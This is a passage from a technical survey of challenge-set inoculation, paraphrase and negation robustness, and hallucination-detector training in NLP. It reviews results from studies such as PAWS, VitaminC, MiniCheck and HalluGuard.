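Liu and colleagues ran the test on five altered sets of entailment examples, using ESIM, which processes words in sequence, and Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order. One set added "and true is true" to each hypothesis to reduce its word overlap with the premise, and another added "and false is not true" to introduce a negation. ESIM needed only 100 examples, equal to under 0.03% of its original training data, to close over 90% of the gap on each of these two sets, and it stayed accurate on the original set. On a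 set with misspelled words, neither model improved much, even when the researchers gave ESIM access to the letters of each word.

A high score after retraining can mislead, as the numerical reasoning set shows. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and Decomposable Attention with 750, but both became substantially less accurate on the original set. Liu and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples. They found that 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and that 95% of these were labeled "neutral". Three simple rules correctly labeled more than 80% of the set.

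Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test that adds a distracting sentence to each passage, has a similar problem. Training on 400 adversarial examples closed about 60% of the gap between one model's scores on the original and adversarial tests, but lowered its score on the original. The distracting sentence always came last, so the model could improve by ignoring whatever was at the end of the passage.

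*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), where the evidence is a table, reports a similar drawback to retraining. Training RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on similar alterations but lowered it on the original tests.

A model can also learn a narrow pattern without losing accuracy on the original set. For example, ESIM could have closed the word-overlap gap by learning to ignore "and true is true", which would not lower its accuracy on ordinary sentences. The result shows that ESIM could handle the added phrase, but not that it had stopped relying on shared words. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024), which studies the method for question answering, discusses this risk of overfitting to quirks of the challenge set.

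The retraining examples need a reasonable balance of labels, as a fair test does. Liu and colleagues excluded a challenge set on antonyms because all its examples had the same label.

### Which models could learn from PAWS

PAWS, the paraphrase dataset built mainly by swapping words, provides a test with far more training data. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs from Quora to the ordinary Quora training set. In a separate experiment, they trained the models on about 49,000 PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, with and without earlier training on 656,000 automatically labelled pairs. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last row gives the accuracy of always answering "not a paraphrase", calculated from the share of paraphrases in each dataset.

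| Model | Quora, before | Quora, after | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 29.0 | 30.0 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| BiLSTM | 34.8 | 57.6 | 71.1 | 80.8 |
| ESIM | 38.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 81.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | 33.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| Decomposable Attention with BiLSTM | not tested | not tested | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| DIIN | 32.8 | 83.8 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
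| BERT | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Always "not a paraphrase" | 68.7 | 68.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

BERT learned the distinction, and so did DIIN, a network that compares words and short phrases across the two sentences. BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5%, so its earlier failure on PAWS came from missing training examples and not from its design.

Decomposable Attention improved by 34 points on Quora, but the last row shows that it could have gained that much simply by answering "not a paraphrase" more often. On Wikipedia, it scored 57.1%, barely better than always giving the same answer. Zhang and colleagues then replaced its word vectors with the output of a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence in order, and accuracy rose to 68.6%, or 88.8% with the earlier training. This is good evidence that the model's design had limited it, because it learned the task once it had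 information about word order.

A shortage of training data can easily look like a limit of a model's design, as ESIM's results show. After training on 12,000 Quora examples, ESIM still scored slightly below the baseline of always giving the same answer. Training on 49,000 Wikipedia examples brought it to only 67.2%, but with the additional 656,000 pairs it reached 81.9%. An inoculation test with a few hundred examples could have led researchers to blame ESIM's design too soon. A failure to improve is stronger evidence of a design limit when there is also a reason to expect it, such as the model ignoring word order.

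What the models learned also depended partly on the source of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues report that DIIN's area under the precision-recall curve on Wikipedia pairs was 46.0% without PAWS training, 70.5% after training on PAWS pairs from Quora, and 92.9% after training on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia. Training on the Quora pairs produced only about half the improvement that training on the Wikipedia pairs did, even though the same word-swapping program helped make both sets.

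### Checking what the detector has learned

Suppose a developer retrains a detector on ordinary grounded claims and on ungrounded claims made by inserting "not". The detector might learn to compare the claim with the evidence, but it could also learn to label a claim "ungrounded" whenever it has high overlap with the evidence, or whenever it contains "not". The table gives invented accuracies for each case.

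| Test claims | Before retraining | Compares with evidence | Rejects high overlap | Rejects "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims with "not" inserted (ungrounded) | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Subject and object swapped (ungrounded) | 15% | 70% | 90% | 15% |
| Copies without "not" (grounded) | 95% | 95% | 10% | 95% |

The first row can't distinguish the three rules. The swaps, an edit type held out of training, reveal the rule about "not". But the overlap rule does better on the swaps than real comparison does, so a developer who tested only on held-out edits would choose the wrong detector. The copies reveal the overlap rule because they are grounded and have high overlap. A crossed design, which varies overlap and support independently, already includes such claims.

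A detector could pass both checks and still have learned how a particular program or language model writes errors. So the developer also needs to test it on naturally occurring hallucinations labeled by people who compared each claim with its evidence.

### Encoders adapted for negation

An embedding detector can miss a distinction because its vectors don't contain it or because it has too little weight in them. In the earlier example with three-number vectors, the third number recorded who bought whom but was too small to affect the cosine much. Multiplying it by 10 in every vector lowers the reversal's cosine with the evidence from 0.990 to 0.333, while the paraphrase's cosine changes only from 0.988 to 0.992.

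Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, proposes that real encoders treat negation in much the same way. The method uses sentences that each have a paraphrase and a negated version. For each number *k* in the vectors, Cao calculates how much it contributes on average to the paraphrase having a higher cosine than the negated version. If *cₖ* is that contribution, scaled so that the largest is 1, then

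weight of number k = exp(a × cₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(a × cⱼ)

where *a* controls how strongly the weights favour negation. Cao reports that the weights significantly improved the handling of both simple and complex negation. Since the encoder itself didn't change, its vectors must already have contained some information about negation. That doesn't mean they also record which company was the buyer. Cao made the negated training sentences by adding or removing words such as "not", and a swap changes the meaning without either.

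Retraining the encoder can have a larger effect, but it has a drawback. For *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. They then trained the encoder MPNet to move each sentence closer to its hedged versions and away from its negated ones. They compared the resulting model, HedgeMPNet, with NegMPNet, an earlier version of the same encoder trained on other negation data.

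| Test | MPNet | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR: rank two contrasting documents for two queries | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: queries that exclude something | 69.3 | 46.8 | 73.1 |
| Cannot: similarity of sentences with negation | 34.9 | 69.4 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |

Random guessing would score 25% on NevIR, because an encoder has to rank the documents correctly for both queries. MPNet scored only 8.1%, probably because it often ranked the same document first for both. HedgeMPNet did much better, but it still got both queries right less than half the time and became worse at ordinary retrieval. If a RAG system uses one encoder both to find passages and to check claims, improving the checking this way could therefore make it retrieve worse passages.

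NegMPNet seems to have learned something narrower. Its score nearly doubled on the Cannot dataset, which was part of its training data. On ExcluIR, which has queries such as a request for an actor's films except a named one, its score fell below the 50% expected from guessing. HedgeMPNet improved on both tests.

HedgeMPNet's training could cause a different problem, though, by making it harder to catch ungrounded claims that drop a qualifier. The training treats "The plane is flying" and "The plane is reportedly flying" as a match, but if the evidence contains only the hedged sentence, the plain one is ungrounded.

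### The same claim with different evidence

Retraining can also use pairs in which the evidence changes and the claim stays the same. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built the VitaminC dataset from revisions to Wikipedia. In one revision, an editor replaced a statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with a statement that this is a superstition. The annotators wrote one claim supported by the old sentence and another supported by the new one. They avoided copying exact phrases where possible, so that supported claims would not share many more words with the evidence than refuted claims did.

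The dataset has 325,724 claim-evidence pairs from real revisions and 163,180 from evidence that annotators edited. Most claims appear with two versions of the evidence, as in the symmetric sets made from the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT, a pretrained language model, on FEVER. When they replaced the evidence with a contrasting version, the model changed its verdict on 56% of claims. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%, while accuracy on the ordinary FEVER test fell from 95.1% to 94.2%. Adding the entailment dataset MNLI instead raised the share of changed verdicts to only 62%, so more training data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

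The 86% may still be optimistic, because annotators made the contrasting evidence with the same method used for part of the training data. A fairer test of transfer uses claims that other teams wrote to make models trained on FEVER fail. Accuracy on those claims rose from 62.0% to 68.8%. This improvement is smaller, but it is harder to attribute to familiar edits.

### From built errors to natural ones

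Schuster and colleagues also tested whether training on PAWS helps a classifier decide if a real Wikipedia revision changed a fact or only the wording. A classifier trained on PAWS had an F1 of 93.4% on PAWS but only 60.5% on the revisions. A program that measured only the size of the edit scored 63.6%, and a classifier trained on real revisions scored 83.2%. Schuster and colleagues think the PAWS training failed because swapping names is unlike what Wikipedia editors do. The classifier compared pairs of sentences and wasn't a hallucination detector, but the result shows that a classifier can score well on constructed edits and still do poorly on real ones.

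A detector trained on one set of constructed errors can fail even on another constructed set. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained HaluCheck, a detector based on small Llama models, using wrong answers from HaluEval and from MedHallu, a set of medical questions. MiniCheck scored how well the context seemed to support each wrong answer, and the researchers discarded those that scored below 0.25. They trained on the rest in order from lowest score to highest, so that the most convincing errors came last.

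The table shows the accuracy of the three-billion-parameter version.

| Training data | MedHallu | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| MedHallu only | 78.4% | 59.3% |
| HaluEval only | 64.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 78.2% | 76.7% |

Training on medical errors alone made the detector worse on HaluEval than it was without training. Training on HaluEval improved its accuracy on medical questions, but by much less than medical training did. Pandit and colleagues attribute these results to overfitting to the style and content of each dataset. When they trained the detector on both, its average accuracy on three other question sets rose from 54.6% to 59.2%, which is still not far above chance if the labels were balanced.

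The one-billion-parameter version shows why F1 alone can be misleading. Its F1 on MedHallu rose from 0.108 to 0.664, but its accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 52.7%. If half the answers were hallucinated, these figures mean that it had mostly learned to flag everything, catching about 95% of the hallucinations but also wrongly flagging about 90% of the correct answers.

*MiniCheck* and HalluGuard offer better evidence about natural errors because both use LLM-AggreFact, which contains human-labelled claims with no deliberately inserted errors. *MiniCheck* describes two ways to make the training data.

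- The first starts with a claim and splits it into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, then writes a document containing all of them. Leaving out one sentence gives a document that probably no longer supports the claim.
- The second starts with a real document and divides it into three parts. GPT-4 summarises each part and checks which facts in the summary still have support when a sentence is missing. It also checks each summary against the other parts of the document.

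Both methods can give the same claim different labels depending on the document, as VitaminC does. Together they produced about 14,000 examples.

Bergeron and colleagues built a larger set for HalluGuard by having Llama-3.3-70B write one claim for each of 86,024 documents. Half the claims were grounded, a quarter contained intrinsic errors, and a quarter contained extrinsic errors. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to prefer a 32-billion-parameter model's verdicts and explanations over those of a much smaller model.

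The table shows how much balanced accuracy changed, in percentage points, on each part of LLM-AggreFact. The first column compares AlignScore with a version of MiniCheck made by training AlignScore on the 14,000 examples. The second compares Qwen3-4B with HalluGuard.

| Dataset | MiniCheck | HalluGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | +11.3 | −3.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| TofuEval, interviews | +2.7 | +0.8 |
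| TofuEval, meetings | +3.3 | −0.4 |
| WiCE | +1.6 | +11.2 |
| REVEAL | +3.5 | −0.2 |
| ClaimVerify | +7.8 | +8.8 |
| FactCheck-GPT | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| ExpertQA | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| LFQA | −0.1 | +3.6 |
| RAGTruth | not included | +0.3 |

After retraining, the reported average rose from 70.4% to 72.7% for MiniCheck and from 73.8% to 75.7% for HalluGuard. Training on constructed errors can therefore help a detector judge unaltered claims, but the improvement was small and uneven. Almost all of HalluGuard's gain came from two of the eleven datasets, WiCE and ClaimVerify, and the average gain on the other nine was about 0.1 points. MiniCheck's largest gain was on AggreFact-CNN, where Seo and colleagues found many wrong or ambiguous labels, so it is hard to tell how much of that gain was real.

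HalluGuard's training also changed two things at once, giving Qwen3-4B new examples and teaching it to imitate a larger model that scored 77.6% on the benchmark. The improvement may have come as much from the imitation as from the hard negatives. MiniCheck's comparison is cleaner because it starts from an existing checker and adds only the new examples and a new output layer for the yes-or-no verdict.

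Neither result shows whether training on reversed relations helps a detector catch the reversals that language models naturally produce. MiniCheck's training examples mostly remove support instead of reversing a relation, and its developers note that contradictions are rare in LLM-AggreFact. HalluGuard's training included contradictions, but its benchmark scores don't separate them from additions. The main results for MiniCheck, HalluGuard and HaluCheck include no test on a type of edit withheld from training. A direct test would train a detector on edits other than subject-object swaps, then report its accuracy separately on constructed swaps, natural reversals and grounded copies.
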